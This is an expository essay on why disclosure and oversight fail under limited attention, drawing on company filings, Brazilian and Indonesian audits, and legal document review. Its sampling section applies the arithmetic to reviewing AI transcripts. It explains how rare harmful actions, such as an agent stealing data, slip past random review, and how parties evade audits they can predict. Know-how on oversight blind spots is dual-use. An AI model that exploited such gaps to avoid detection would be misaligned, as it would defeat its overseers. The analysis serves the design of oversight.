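A grade can only be as good as the measurement behind it. Grades work fairly well for hygiene because nearly all customers want more of it and an inspector can check it against a list. They work much less well for health insurance. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie points out that one customer may want the cheapest insurer and another the best care at any price, so a single rating would not mean the same thing to both. Insurers might also try to raise their grade even where its criteria were wrong for them.

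The grader also needs to be independent of the party being graded. Since December 2020, Apple has required app developers to write their own privacy labels, which are short tables in its app store listing the data each app collects. Kollnig and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, examined 1,759 iPhone apps and compared the labels with what the apps contained and sent. Most of the apps labeled as collecting no data included tracking software, and most contacted a known tracking company as soon as they were opened. An inaccurate label may be worse than a long policy that nobody reads, because it falsely reassures careful customers. Los Angeles inspectors do not work for the restaurants, but Makofske's results show that this independence does not fully protect their grades from pressure.

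Finally, the reader must be able and willing to act on the summary. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and the law professor Adam Chilton (2016) tested simplified privacy notices and a warning label on people they asked for sensitive personal information. The simpler versions made little or no difference to what people understood, what they agreed to reveal or what they expected to happen to their data. This suggests that length was not the main obstacle. People may have ignored the short versions as they ignore long ones, or they may have already decided to answer the questions before they saw any notice.

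A diner who sees a C can walk to the restaurant next door, and one who sees the score before leaving home has more choice. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that after the review site Yelp began to show San Francisco's hygiene scores on restaurants' pages, Yelp's measure of customers' intentions to buy fell by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only on the pages of restaurants with poor scores and high-risk violations reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received one alert became less likely to receive another.

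## Company filings

Investors have much better reasons to read disclosures than diners or software customers do. Companies listed in the United States must file an annual report, the 10-K, and three shorter quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. Fund managers and analysts use these reports in their jobs. They know accounting, have software that can search any document, and can make money by being the first to notice a problem.

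Their reading can also protect people who read nothing. A share has one price at a time, so if a few large traders learn that a company is in trouble and sell, everyone who buys afterwards pays less. The informed-minority argument held up poorly for software licences, but it should be strongest here.

### Why annual reports doubled in length

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) analysed 75,991 annual reports by 10,452 companies. Between 1996 and 2013 the median report grew from 23,000 words to nearly 50,000, and the text became more repetitive, more standardised and harder to read, with fewer specific names, dates and figures. A report of 50,000 words takes about three and a half hours to read at an average pace. An analyst who follows 20 companies and reads for six hours a day could still finish all their annual reports in about 12 days. A fund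 that chooses among thousands of companies would need a large staff to do this.

To find out what companies had added, Dyer and colleagues used a statistical method that infers topics from words that tend to occur together. Of the 150 topics it found, three accounted for virtually all of the growth: the current value of assets, the company's internal controls over its accounts, and the risks it faces. The text on each of the three grew sharply when a new rule on it took effect. Changes in the companies themselves, such as greater complexity or a higher risk of lawsuits, explained little of the trend. Even companies to which a rule hardly applied wrote more, often in standard phrases.

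The SEC sets some of these rules, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which issues American accounting standards, sets others. Their requirements can overlap, so a company may describe the same risk in several parts of one report. As with the mortgage forms, each requirement may be sensible by itself, but the reader has to deal with all the resulting disclosures together.

Earlier research that Dyer and colleagues cite found that share prices reflected less of the information in long or hard-to-read reports at the time of filing, and drifted more afterwards. Dyer and colleagues do not themselves conclude that longer reports are worse, and some of the added text is surely useful to someone. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, warns against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in a study as broad as theirs.

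### A legal reason to disclose too much

Companies can also be sued for leaving something out. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered how much they must include. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC's voting shares from TSC's founder and his family, and then acquired the company. The dispute concerned the proxy statement, the document that asks shareholders for their votes. An SEC rule prohibits proxy statements from omitting any "material" fact needed to keep them from being misleading.

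The lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this test too broad, partly because managers afraid of liability might bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It held that a fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would give it weight when they vote.

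The decision made the reader's limited attention part of the legal test, but companies still have an incentive to include too much. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a court will find a fact material, and that a lawsuit over its omission would cost $10 million. Omitting the fact then has an expected cost of $100,000, while adding a paragraph about it costs perhaps a few hundred dollars. The company does not pay for the time thousands of investors spend reading that paragraph, which is the problem Simon described in 1971.

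### Prices that react late

If professionals read filings carefully, share prices should react when a filing contains news. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) tested this using the complete history of American companies' annual and quarterly reports. Companies usually start from last year's text and change what they need to, so a large change in wording may mean that something has happened.

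Cohen and colleagues compared each report with the same company's report from a year earlier, using several standard measures of how similar two texts are. One of them, the Jaccard measure, is easy to calculate:

similarity = different words found in both texts ÷ different words found in either text.

If last year's report said "sales depend on one large customer" and this year's says "sales depend on one large customer, now insolvent", the texts share six of eight words, so their similarity is 0.75. The measure shows that the text has changed, but not that the two new words are alarming.

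Changes in annual reports predicted companies' later earnings, profitability, news announcements and even bankruptcies. An investor who bought shares in the companies that changed their reports least and bet against those that changed them most would have earned up to 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year, beyond what standard models of risk and return predict. This is the return on the most profitable version of the strategy, before trading costs.

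Share prices did not react when the changed reports came out. If investors had read the changes but underestimated their importance, prices should have moved part of the way at once and the rest later. Cohen and colleagues conclude that investors were inattentive. Lower risk is also an unlikely explanation for the low later returns, since the changes helped predict bankruptcy.

Some analysts may have read all of this year's report and still missed a change because they did not have last year's open beside it. Dyer and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which prices responded less to the management's discussion of results when its text had changed little from the year before. This suggests that some investors noticed new wording, at least in that section.

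Reading was probably the limiting factor here. The reports were public, the changes contained real information, and traders could act on them and had a large financial incentive to do so. A shortage of time was only part of the problem, because a computer can compare two documents in seconds. Investors apparently hadn't realised that the comparison was worth making, so their expertise and money did not remove the limit.

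### When withholding information helps the reader

In *Attention Management* (2020), the economists Elliot Lipnowski, Laurent Mathevet and Dong Wei show that extra information can do harm when reading takes effort, even if the discloser has no wish to mislead anyone. A reader with unlimited attention could ignore whatever is useless. In their model, the discloser first decides what information to make available. The reader then decides how much of it to take in, weighing better decisions against the effort of reading. The discloser cares only about the quality of the decision.

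An investor might have time to study a company's debts or its new product, but not both. An adviser decides which documents to pass on.

| Issue | Losses avoided by studying it | Cost of the effort | Net benefit to the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| New product | $80 | $20 | $60 |

If the adviser passes on both, the investor studies the product, because it offers the larger net benefit. If the adviser holds back the product documents, the investor studies the debts, which is still better than studying nothing, and avoids another $20 of losses. If there were only one issue, holding it back would leave the investor less informed without directing attention to anything better. Lipnowski and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which attention takes effort rather than having a fixed limit. Full disclosure is always best when there is only one issue,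 but not always when there are several.

The result depends on the adviser ignoring the investor's effort. Withholding documents lowers the investor's net benefit from $60 to $50, so an adviser who took the effort into account would pass on both sets. The adviser must also be well-meaning and know which issue matters more. A company reporting on itself may know which issue matters more without being well-meaning.

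In a follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), the same economists work out what a discloser should withhold. In their main example, a teacher prepares a student for an exam set by someone else. The answer to each question is "true" (1), "false" (−1) or "uncertain" (0), and the student may give any number in between. A student who answers *a* when the correct value is θ scores

4 − (*a* − θ)².

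In this model, telling "true" from "uncertain" takes as much effort as telling "true" from "false", but moves the student's answer only half as far. A student who finds attention difficult may therefore ignore the finer distinction, and the teacher can sometimes do better by not offering it. When attention takes fairly little effort, the teacher should present some true or false answers as uncertain. When it takes more effort, the teacher should make uncertain answers look more positive or negative than they are.

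This would be dangerous advice for company reports, because a company that described a loss as possible when it was certain would risk breaking the rule against misleading statements. The model better supports leaving out minor subjects altogether, as judges do when they keep evidence from a jury. The follow-up cites earlier work with examples in which excluding evidence reduces sentencing errors.

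### When the discloser floods the reader

In *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (2017), the economist Petra Persson considers a discloser with the opposite motive, a seller who would rather not reveal an unfavourable fact about a product. The buyer intends to buy the product but would change their mind on learning that fact. Because the law requires disclosure, the seller truthfully discloses the fact but adds many others that are irrelevant to the purchase.

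The buyer cannot tell which topic matters and has time to study only a few. With time for one, chosen at random,

chance of finding the important fact = 1 ÷ number of topics disclosed.

A buyer who can study only one topic has a 50% chance of picking the relevant one if the seller adds one irrelevant topic, and a 1% chance if the seller adds 99. Persson's buyer can study two topics, which doubles these chances but does not change the argument. As the cost of adding topics falls towards zero, the seller adds more of them, until the buyer decides as if there were no disclosure law.

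The result depends on each assumption. If the buyer needed persuading, the seller would want to explain the product's advantages clearly. If the buyer could recognise the relevant topic, adding irrelevant ones would not hide it, and if adding topics were expensive, the seller would add fewer. The assumption that the buyer cannot recognise the relevant topic fits professional investors less well than consumers. An analyst who worries about a company's debts knows where to find them, and searching for a word takes no longer in 200 pages than in 20. Flooding should work better when the analyst does not know what to look for, as with the unnoticed changes to filings described in *Lazy Prices*.

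Requiring short, clear disclosure may not solve the problem either, because the seller can complicate the product itself. Persson's example is a landlord who splits the rent into separate charges, such as maintenance, parking and laundry. Even if the landlord explains every charge clearly, the tenant may have too many to weigh. Persson suggests that regulators may then need to control the product's design.

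Flooding can also work by dividing readers. *Controlling Collective Attention* models politicians with something to hide, who spread limited disclosure thinly over many subjects to prevent an investigation. Citizens who interpret the same data differently then disagree about what it shows, and cannot coordinate to hold anyone to account. More reading time might do little good if citizens still disagreed afterwards.

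It is hard to tell how much companies flood their readers on purpose. *The information content of 10-K file size change* (2020) reports results broadly consistent with managers using longer reports to obscure bad news. But a company in trouble also has more to explain, so length alone is poor evidence of intent. Dyer and colleagues' finding that new rules caused most of the growth suggests that flooding is not the main reason the typical report doubled in length. Flooding could still explain why some companies' reports grew more than others in a given year.

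### Machine readers and companies that write for them

Language models can read every filing in full, so they might remove the limit. In *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) tried to measure how much they help by having GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, summarise a sample of management discussions and earnings calls from 2009 to 2020. They then checked whether the tone of the summaries or of the originals better explained how share prices moved at the time. They reported that the summaries did better, but withdrew the paper in October 2025 after one of them could not replicate key results. It therefore provides no reliable evidence that summaries improve on the filings.

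A model may have learned during training what later happened to the companies, which would be a problem for any new version of this test. Kim and colleagues therefore ran an additional test on later filings.

A good summary of one filing could also omit the useful information that investors missed in *Lazy Prices*, which was the difference between two filings. A model that reads only the newer filing cannot identify which sentences have changed, while one that receives both can list the changes, but someone has to think to ask for them.

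Companies can respond to machine readers too. The finance researchers Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang used records of automated downloads from the SEC's public database to estimate how much of each company's readership was software. Companies that expected more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process. After 2011, when other researchers published a list of words that count as negative in financial writing, these companies also used fewer of the listed words. Many programs measured a report's tone by counting such words, so a company could make its report score as more positive without having better news.

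Current language models are harder to fool in this way because they can recognise bad news in neutral words. But companies can test a draft on the same models that investors use and revise it until the models' summaries sound better. Companies may also have learned from *Lazy Prices* that changes attract attention, which gives them a reason to keep old wording. A method that works well on past filings may therefore work less well once companies know about it.

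### The SEC's attempt to shorten filings

The SEC has treated excessive length as a problem for years and began reviewing its disclosure rules in 2013. Its current effort goes much further. The SEC held a roundtable on executive pay disclosure in 2025, and in January 2026 its chair, Paul Atkins, announced a review of all of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure requirements for listed companies. His statement, *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), cites the passage in *TSC* about trivial information. Lofchie's *SEC Chair Targets "Avalanche" of Immaterial Disclosures* reports that Atkins compared the regulation's original size to a gym locker and its present size to an AI data centre.

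Several proposals followed in 2026:

- In May, the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones, as Atkins explained in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses Proposed Amendments for Semiannual Reporting* (2026).
- Another proposal in May would extend lighter disclosure requirements to many more companies. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026), the SEC estimates that 81% of current public companies would fall into the category that it wants to expand.
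- In September, it proposed dropping the separate annual report that companies send to shareholders, and the rule that makes them publish shareholders' proposals.
- In November, it proposed simpler disclosure of executive pay, focused on the chief executive and the chief financial officer. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) explains that if the SEC adopts the rule in 2027, most companies will first have to follow it in their 2029 proxy statements.

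In a 2015 survey cited in JD Supra's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*, investors said the ideal length of a proxy statement was 25 pages, while the average at large and medium-sized American companies was 80.

But cutting pages does not always make filings easier to read. The SEC argues that the annual report to shareholders repeats financial information from the 10-K. The Pulitzer Center, in *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*, replies that the annual report is easier to find, usually easier to read, and sometimes contains additional information. Abolishing it would reduce the total number of pages but remove the version that an ordinary shareholder is most likely to understand. The proposals on annual reports and executive pay also do not address the three topics that made the 10-K so long, although the wider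 review of Regulation S-K could cover the section on risks.

The other objection is that many people use filings without reading them in full. The Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, says that reporters and researchers use shareholders' proposals to investigate supply chains and environmental wrongdoing. They can search thousands of documents for one supplier's name, and ten extra pages in each add almost no work. If the SEC removes those pages, better search software cannot recover them. More than a dozen state treasurers have also objected that the September proposal would weaken transparency and accountability.

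Filings can also serve as evidence in later lawsuits. A filing records what a company told investors on a particular date, so the company cannot easily deny it afterwards. A sentence that nobody noticed at the time may help show, years later, that managers knew about a defect or misled shareholders. Counting only the investors who read a section when it appears therefore underestimates its value.

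These uses are a reason to keep the full record and make the important parts easier to find, much as San Diego posts a single letter grade on the door and keeps the detailed inspection results online. For company reports, the SEC could require a marked copy that shows every change from the previous year. Investors would then see the changes that *Lazy Prices* suggests they missed, and journalists and courts would still have the full report. Companies might rewrite harmless sentences to hide the important changes among them, so the SEC would also need to discourage unnecessary revisions.

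## Random audits of Brazilian towns

The remedies considered so far make disclosures shorter or easier to search. An overseer can also leave them as they are and study a small random sample thoroughly. In 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller's office, the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money.

### The draw and the audit

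The first draw selected 26 municipalities, one in each state, and later draws selected 50 and then 60. The CGU held the draws in public alongside the national lottery and invited journalists, political parties and civic groups to watch. Ferraz and Finan (2008) report in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* that about 92% of Brazil's 5,500 municipalities were eligible. The rest were mostly state capitals and coastal cities.

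After each draw, the CGU listed the federal funds each selected town had received in the previous few years and ordered inspections of particular projects, such as a new school or a purchase of medicine. Between 10 and 15 auditors then spent about ten days in the town. They went through the accounts, checked that the buildings and services existed, and heard complaints from residents. In São Francisco do Conde, auditors found that the town had paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million. The contractor's receipts added up to the full R$5 million, so comparing receipts with payments would not have exposed the fraud. But the contractor had no construction experience, had hired another company to do the work for R$1.8 million, and had given the mayor's family an apartment.

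The CGU sent each report to prosecutors, the federal court of accounts and the town's legislature, and released a summary online and to the media.

An audit took roughly 100 to 150 days of work, so auditing every eligible town in one year would have needed 2,000 to 3,000 full-time auditors. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, count between 120 and 340 audits a year from 2003 to 2012, or about 2% to 7% of the eligible towns each year.

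### Elections after the findings came out

Brazil held municipal elections in October 2004, and the lottery determined whether voters could learn the findings before they voted. Ferraz and Finan compared 205 towns whose reports came out before the election with 168 whose reports came out afterwards. All the towns had first-term mayors who could stand for re-election.

On average, an audit before the election made no significant difference to the mayor's chance of re-election, but this average combines gains for honest mayors with losses for corrupt ones. Where auditors had found two violations linked to corruption, publishing them before the election lowered the mayor's chance by 7 percentage points, and where they had found three, by almost 14. Where auditors found no corruption and the town had a local radio station, the mayor's chance rose by 17 points. Voters apparently assumed that most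 mayors were somewhat corrupt, and changed their minds when a report was better or worse than they expected.

The size of the penalty is uncertain. These estimates leave out 11 towns with more than five violations. With those towns included, the estimated effect of each extra violation is about half as large and could be zero.

Few voters are likely to have read the reports themselves. Radio stations and rival candidates seem to have spread the findings. In one small town in the state of Alagoas, the challenger publicised the report with pamphlets and a large screen in the town centre, and won by 200 votes. Ferraz and Finan found that voters punished corruption more in towns with a local AM radio station, but only 27% of the towns had one.

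### Less corruption in later audits

The lottery picked some towns more than once. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used these repeats to test whether an audit changes what a town does afterwards. In each round from 2006 to 2013, they compared towns that had been audited before with towns facing their first audit. The previously audited towns had about 8% fewer acts of corruption. An audit also made later legal action, such as a police raid or a mayor's conviction, 20% more likely.

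In a 2017 version of the study, Avis and colleagues report that audits also reduced corruption in neighbouring towns, but only in those with local media. Each additional audited neighbour reduced a town's corruption by 7.5% if the town had AM radio and by 10.4% if it had local television. Mayors who could not run again responded to audits about as much as those who could, which suggests that they feared prosecutors more than voters. In the researchers' model, the threat of legal punishment accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption.

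Avis and colleagues tested whether mayors had learned to hide corruption better and found no support for this, although studies based on audit reports cannot count what auditors missed. The benefits for residents are less clear than the fall in violations. *Avaliação de impacto das auditorias da CGU nos recursos do FUNDEF* (2015), an article in the CGU's own journal, found that after four years schools in audited towns had 2.3% more audiovisual and computing equipment than schools elsewhere, but did not differ significantly on three other measures.

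An experiment in 2009 tested deterrence more directly. The CGU told 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. According to Avis and colleagues, the announcement raised each town's risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points and reduced the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%.

### Village roads in Indonesia

Brazil's lottery doesn't show how much more an overseer would gain by auditing every town. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken had officials tell a random selection of villages that auditors would certainly come and would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

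To measure theft independently of the auditors, engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. They also checked local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken built four short test roads to learn how much material is normally lost without theft. The gap between what a village said it had spent and what the engineers thought the road had cost was about 28% in villages without the promised audit. The certainty of an audit cut the gap by about 8 percentage points.

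Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor the spending themselves. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some also received anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but total missing spending fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Missing wages fell substantially in villages that received only invitations, probably because workers came to defend their own pay, but theft of materials continued. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, later argued that the small average effect hides a difference between villages. In their analysis of the experiment, participation greatly reduced missing spending in villages where no audit was due but had no effect in the others.

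About a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, so audit coverage was no longer the main limit. Auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as a missing receipt or an improper tender, and could not prove theft in court. Audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years.

### How many records to read

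Corruption was so common in Brazil that a very small sample would have revealed it. Auditors found it in at least 73% of the towns that Ferraz and Finan studied, so three towns picked at random would include at least one corrupt town 98% of the time. Rarer misconduct needs a larger sample. If a share *p* of all records is bad and an overseer reads *n* of them at random, then

chance of reading at least one bad record = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

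The term (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that every record in the sample is good. For 95% confidence of finding a bad one, it must fall to 0.05. When *p* is small, this happens when *n* times *p* is about 3, so

records to read ≈ 3 ÷ *p*.

The overseer needs to read about 300 records if one in 100 is bad, and about 300,000 if one in 100,000 is bad. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

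For AI transcripts, the work also depends on length. The table assumes three transcript lengths and the earlier reading speed of about 114,000 tokens in a six-hour day.

| Assumed length of each transcript | Reader-days if 1 in 100 is bad | Reader-days if 1 in 100,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 26 | 26,000 |
| 100,000 tokens | 260 | 260,000 |
| 2 million tokens | 5,250 | 5.25 million |

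A small team could manage 26 reader-days in a week or two. At 250 working days a year, 26,000 reader-days would take one person about 105 years.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate how common a problem could be when a sample contains no cases of it. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that a complication they have not seen in *n* operations may still occur in up to 3 of every *n*. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, applies the formula to proofreading, where 20 pages without a typo show only that fewer than about 15% of pages contain one.

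Anthropic's reviewers read about 50 transcripts a week, or 2,600 a year. If they chose these at random, which they do not, and found nothing wrong in a year, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one transcript in 870 was bad. With 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, that would still allow roughly 58,000 to 115,000 bad ones every week.

### Estimating, deterring and catching

The sample size an overseer needs depends on what the sample is for. Estimating how common a problem is takes little reading. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), estimates how much tax people fail to pay partly from random audits. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), it randomly audited between about 12,800 and 14,700 returns for each year from 2006 to 2011 to represent more than 130 million, or about one return in 10,000.

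Deterrence depends on each party's chance of being audited, so a sample large enough to estimate a rate may be far too small to deter anyone. A Brazilian town's chance of selection in a single draw averaged only 1.3%. Over a mayor's four-year term, the chance ranged from 8.6% in the state of Minas Gerais to 26.4% in Rio de Janeiro. The official from the first section stands to gain 10 from a bribe and lose 60 if punished. If every audit led to punishment, the expected loss would be about 5 in Minas Gerais and 16 in Rio de Janeiro, so only the official in Rio would refuse the bribe. Mayors did not know how many draws the CGU would hold, and their guesses mattered more than the true odds. All this evidence concerns people who fear prison or losing office, and it may not carry over to AI agents.

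Sampling is a poor way to catch every bad case, because on average it catches only the share it samples. If 1% of 50 million transcripts are bad, a random sample of 300 will probably reveal the problem but contain only about three of the 500,000 bad transcripts.

### When sampling fails

A random sample will almost certainly miss a single disastrous event. If one transcript in 50 million records an attempt to steal a company's data, an overseer who reads 300,000 at random has a 0.6% chance of seeing it. Investigators who sample an AI agent's messages after an incident can estimate how often it behaved in a certain way, but they may miss the one message that explains why.

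The formula also assumes that readers recognise every bad record they read. If they recognise only one in five bad records, they must read five times as many records. When one record in 100 is bad, that means reading 1,500 instead of 300. If a bad record looks exactly like a good one, no sample is large enough. The auditors in São Francisco do Conde could find out who had built the road and what it should have cost, but someone reading a transcript may have no such outside evidence.

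Sampling works less well when the overseen party knows what the overseer will examine. In the Indonesian villages, auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who had worked on it. When officials knew an audit was coming, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project. Olken thinks this was probably a substitute for stealing, though he could not rule out that relatives were more reliable workers. Officials can also benefit from knowing when audits will happen. For a draw in 2016, the CGU (2016) exempted towns it had audited recently, so their mayors knew they would not be audited in that round. Avis and colleagues cite research showing that in Puerto Rico, where mayors could predict the audits, reports published just before an election reduced corruption only temporarily.

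Finally, an audit after the event cannot undo some harm. In the town of Urbano Santos, CGU auditors found one school had served no lunches for a year, although the town had received money for them. A court can recover the money, but the children have already missed the meals. When a single mistake could do serious and lasting damage, the overseer needs to check the action before it happens.

### Reading the riskiest records first

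When misconduct is rare, most records in a random sample show none. Risk-weighted sampling gives suspicious records a higher chance of selection. Ash and colleagues trained a model to predict corruption from towns' budgets. In their simulations, audits targeted by the model found almost twice as many corrupt towns as the same number of random audits.

Brazil has moved in this direction. The CGU's ordinance *Portaria No 2.008, de 7 de agosto de 2015* allows the agency to choose towns by lottery or by a "vulnerability matrix" of indicators such as economic development and transparency. Its 2023 guidance, *Orientação SFC 4*, also tells auditors to set priorities by risk in their annual plan. But the ordinance requires the CGU to publish the matrix online, which may help a mayor work out whether auditors are likely to come.

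Targeting also creates a blind spot. Suppose a model marks 1,000 of 100,000 records as high risk, and an overseer reads 500 of these and 500 of the other 99,000. The overseer finds 100 bad records in the high-risk group and five in the low-risk group. Each high-risk record in the sample stands for two, and each low-risk record for 198, so the estimate is

(100 × 2) + (5 × 198) = 200 + 990 = 1,190 bad records.

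The second figure is rough because it comes from only five cases, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 2,300. But an overseer who read the entire high-risk group and nothing else would find about 200 bad records and not know the others existed. If the overseer then trained the next model only on those results, that model would probably miss the same kinds of bad records.

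The IRS deals with this by using only random audits to estimate unpaid tax and to train the model that selects risky returns for other audits. Lawyers who use software to sort documents can similarly check the software by reading a random sample of what it set aside.

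## Document review in lawsuits

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand that the other hand over documents on particular subjects, a process called discovery. The party that holds the documents searches for them, and lawyers call a document "responsive" if it falls within the request. A large company may have millions of emails and files, far more than its lawyers can read, so software now does much of the review. Researchers have measured how many responsive documents both the software and the lawyers miss.

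### A fifth instead of three quarters

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested a keyword search system on documents for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. At 250 words a page, one person would need about 1,000 six-hour days to read it all.

The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents on each subject. They read what the paralegals found and asked for more searches as often as they liked. Each search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough.

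Blair and Maron estimated what the searches had missed by drawing random samples from the parts of the remaining collection that seemed richest in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that the documents came from outside their search results. The searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents across the 40 requests measured. That figure is an upper limit because the samples left out other parts of the collection.

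The documents the lawyers received probably misled them, because 79% were relevant. Someone who reads only the results of a search can tell how many of them are useful, but not how many useful documents the search missed. The paralegals could not foresee every word that would appear in the relevant documents. When a lawyer ran five of the searches instead, average recall was 15% rather than 11%, a difference that could be due to chance.

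### How technology-assisted review works

Technology-assisted review reduces the need to guess the right words, because a program learns them from examples. A typical review has five steps:

1. Lawyers who know the case read some documents and label each one responsive or not.
2. A program learns which features distinguish the two groups, and gives every unread document a score.
3. People read the documents with the highest scores. In a version called continuous active learning, the program also learns from these decisions and keeps re-ranking the rest.
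4. The team stops when it finds few new responsive documents, and sets the rest aside.
5. Someone reads a random sample of the discarded pile to estimate how many responsive documents are still in it.

Suppose a company has 100,000 documents. Its lawyers read the 10,000 with the highest scores and find 4,000 responsive ones. They then read a random 1,500 of the 90,000 they discarded and find 15 responsive documents, or 1%. Lawyers call this rate elusion. The estimates are

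documents missed = 1% × 90,000 = 900

recall = documents found ÷ (found + missed) = 4,000 ÷ 4,900 ≈ 82%.

Because 15 is a small number, the lawyers could plausibly have missed about 500 to 1,500 relevant documents, which puts recall between 73% and 89%. They have read 11,500 documents instead of 100,000, and unlike Blair and Maron's lawyers, they have a rough estimate of how many they missed.

Low elusion does not guarantee high recall. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes an agreed court order in *James v. Cerebras* that allows elusion of up to 3%. In the example, 3% elusion would mean 2,700 missed documents and only 60% recall. For most of Blair and Maron's requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a search that found nothing would have met a 3% limit. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), according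 to the law firm Sidley, the parties disputed whether to use recall or elusion. Recall is more informative but harder to estimate when responsive documents are rare.

### Compared with reading everything

Grossman and Cormack (2011) asked in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* whether people would do better by reading every document. They used a 2009 exercise, hosted by the US standards agency NIST, in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. Grossman and Cormack took four results from the University of Waterloo and one from H5, a legal search company. For comparison, they estimated the results of a full manual review from samples of about 7,000 documents that law students and professional reviewers had read. A senior lawyer settled disagreements about which documents were responsive.

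| Subject of the request | Recall, machine-assisted | Recall, manual | Precision, machine-assisted | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under one accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
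| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

People in the machine-assisted reviews read 1.9% of the collection on average. Waterloo's four reviews took about 118 hours in total, and reviewers spent about three seconds on each document the program had ranked.

The difference in precision is far too large to be chance. The difference in average recall is not statistically significant, and it comes from only two of the five requests. Manual reviewers can have very low precision without being very careless. Waterloo's results imply that only about 2,500 documents concerned prepaid deals, so reviewers who wrongly marked about 4% of the others as relevant would have a precision of 5%.

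Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 responsive documents that professional reviewers had missed. They judged 65% of these misses to be plain mistakes and only 4% to be open to reasonable disagreement. One reviewer looking for evidence of document destruction had rejected an email whose author planned to spend the morning shredding. People who look at every document can therefore still miss responsive ones.

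The comparison has some weaknesses, several of which Grossman and Cormack acknowledge. They chose two of the eleven teams because these seemed most likely to show that machine-assisted review could outperform manual review, and Cormack worked on Waterloo's entry. Teams could also consult the senior lawyer whose judgment settled disputes, although the manual reviewers had more detailed written guidance. The results therefore show what skilled teams can do, but are weaker evidence of what an ordinary law firm would achieve. According to the exercise's official overview for 2011, quoted on the blog of the software company CloudNine, several teams reached recall about as high as the evaluation methods could reasonably measure. This offers some broader support, but it is not fully independent because Grossman and Cormack helped to coordinate the exercise.

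### How the courts came to accept it

In 2012 a federal magistrate judge in New York, Andrew Peck, issued the first opinion approving technology-assisted review, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. The opinion cites the 2011 study (Grossman and Cormack, *Selected Court Citations*), and Peck had commented on a draft of that study. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026) explains that he approved the method for suitable cases with many documents, provided the lawyers checked its quality and kept the cost in proportion to the case.

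Peck wrote two more opinions on the subject by 2016. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* credits the three opinions with making the method acceptable, then routine, and finally a choice for the party that holds the documents. The law helped by not demanding perfection. A lawyer must certify that a reasonable inquiry supports the response but does not have to read every document.

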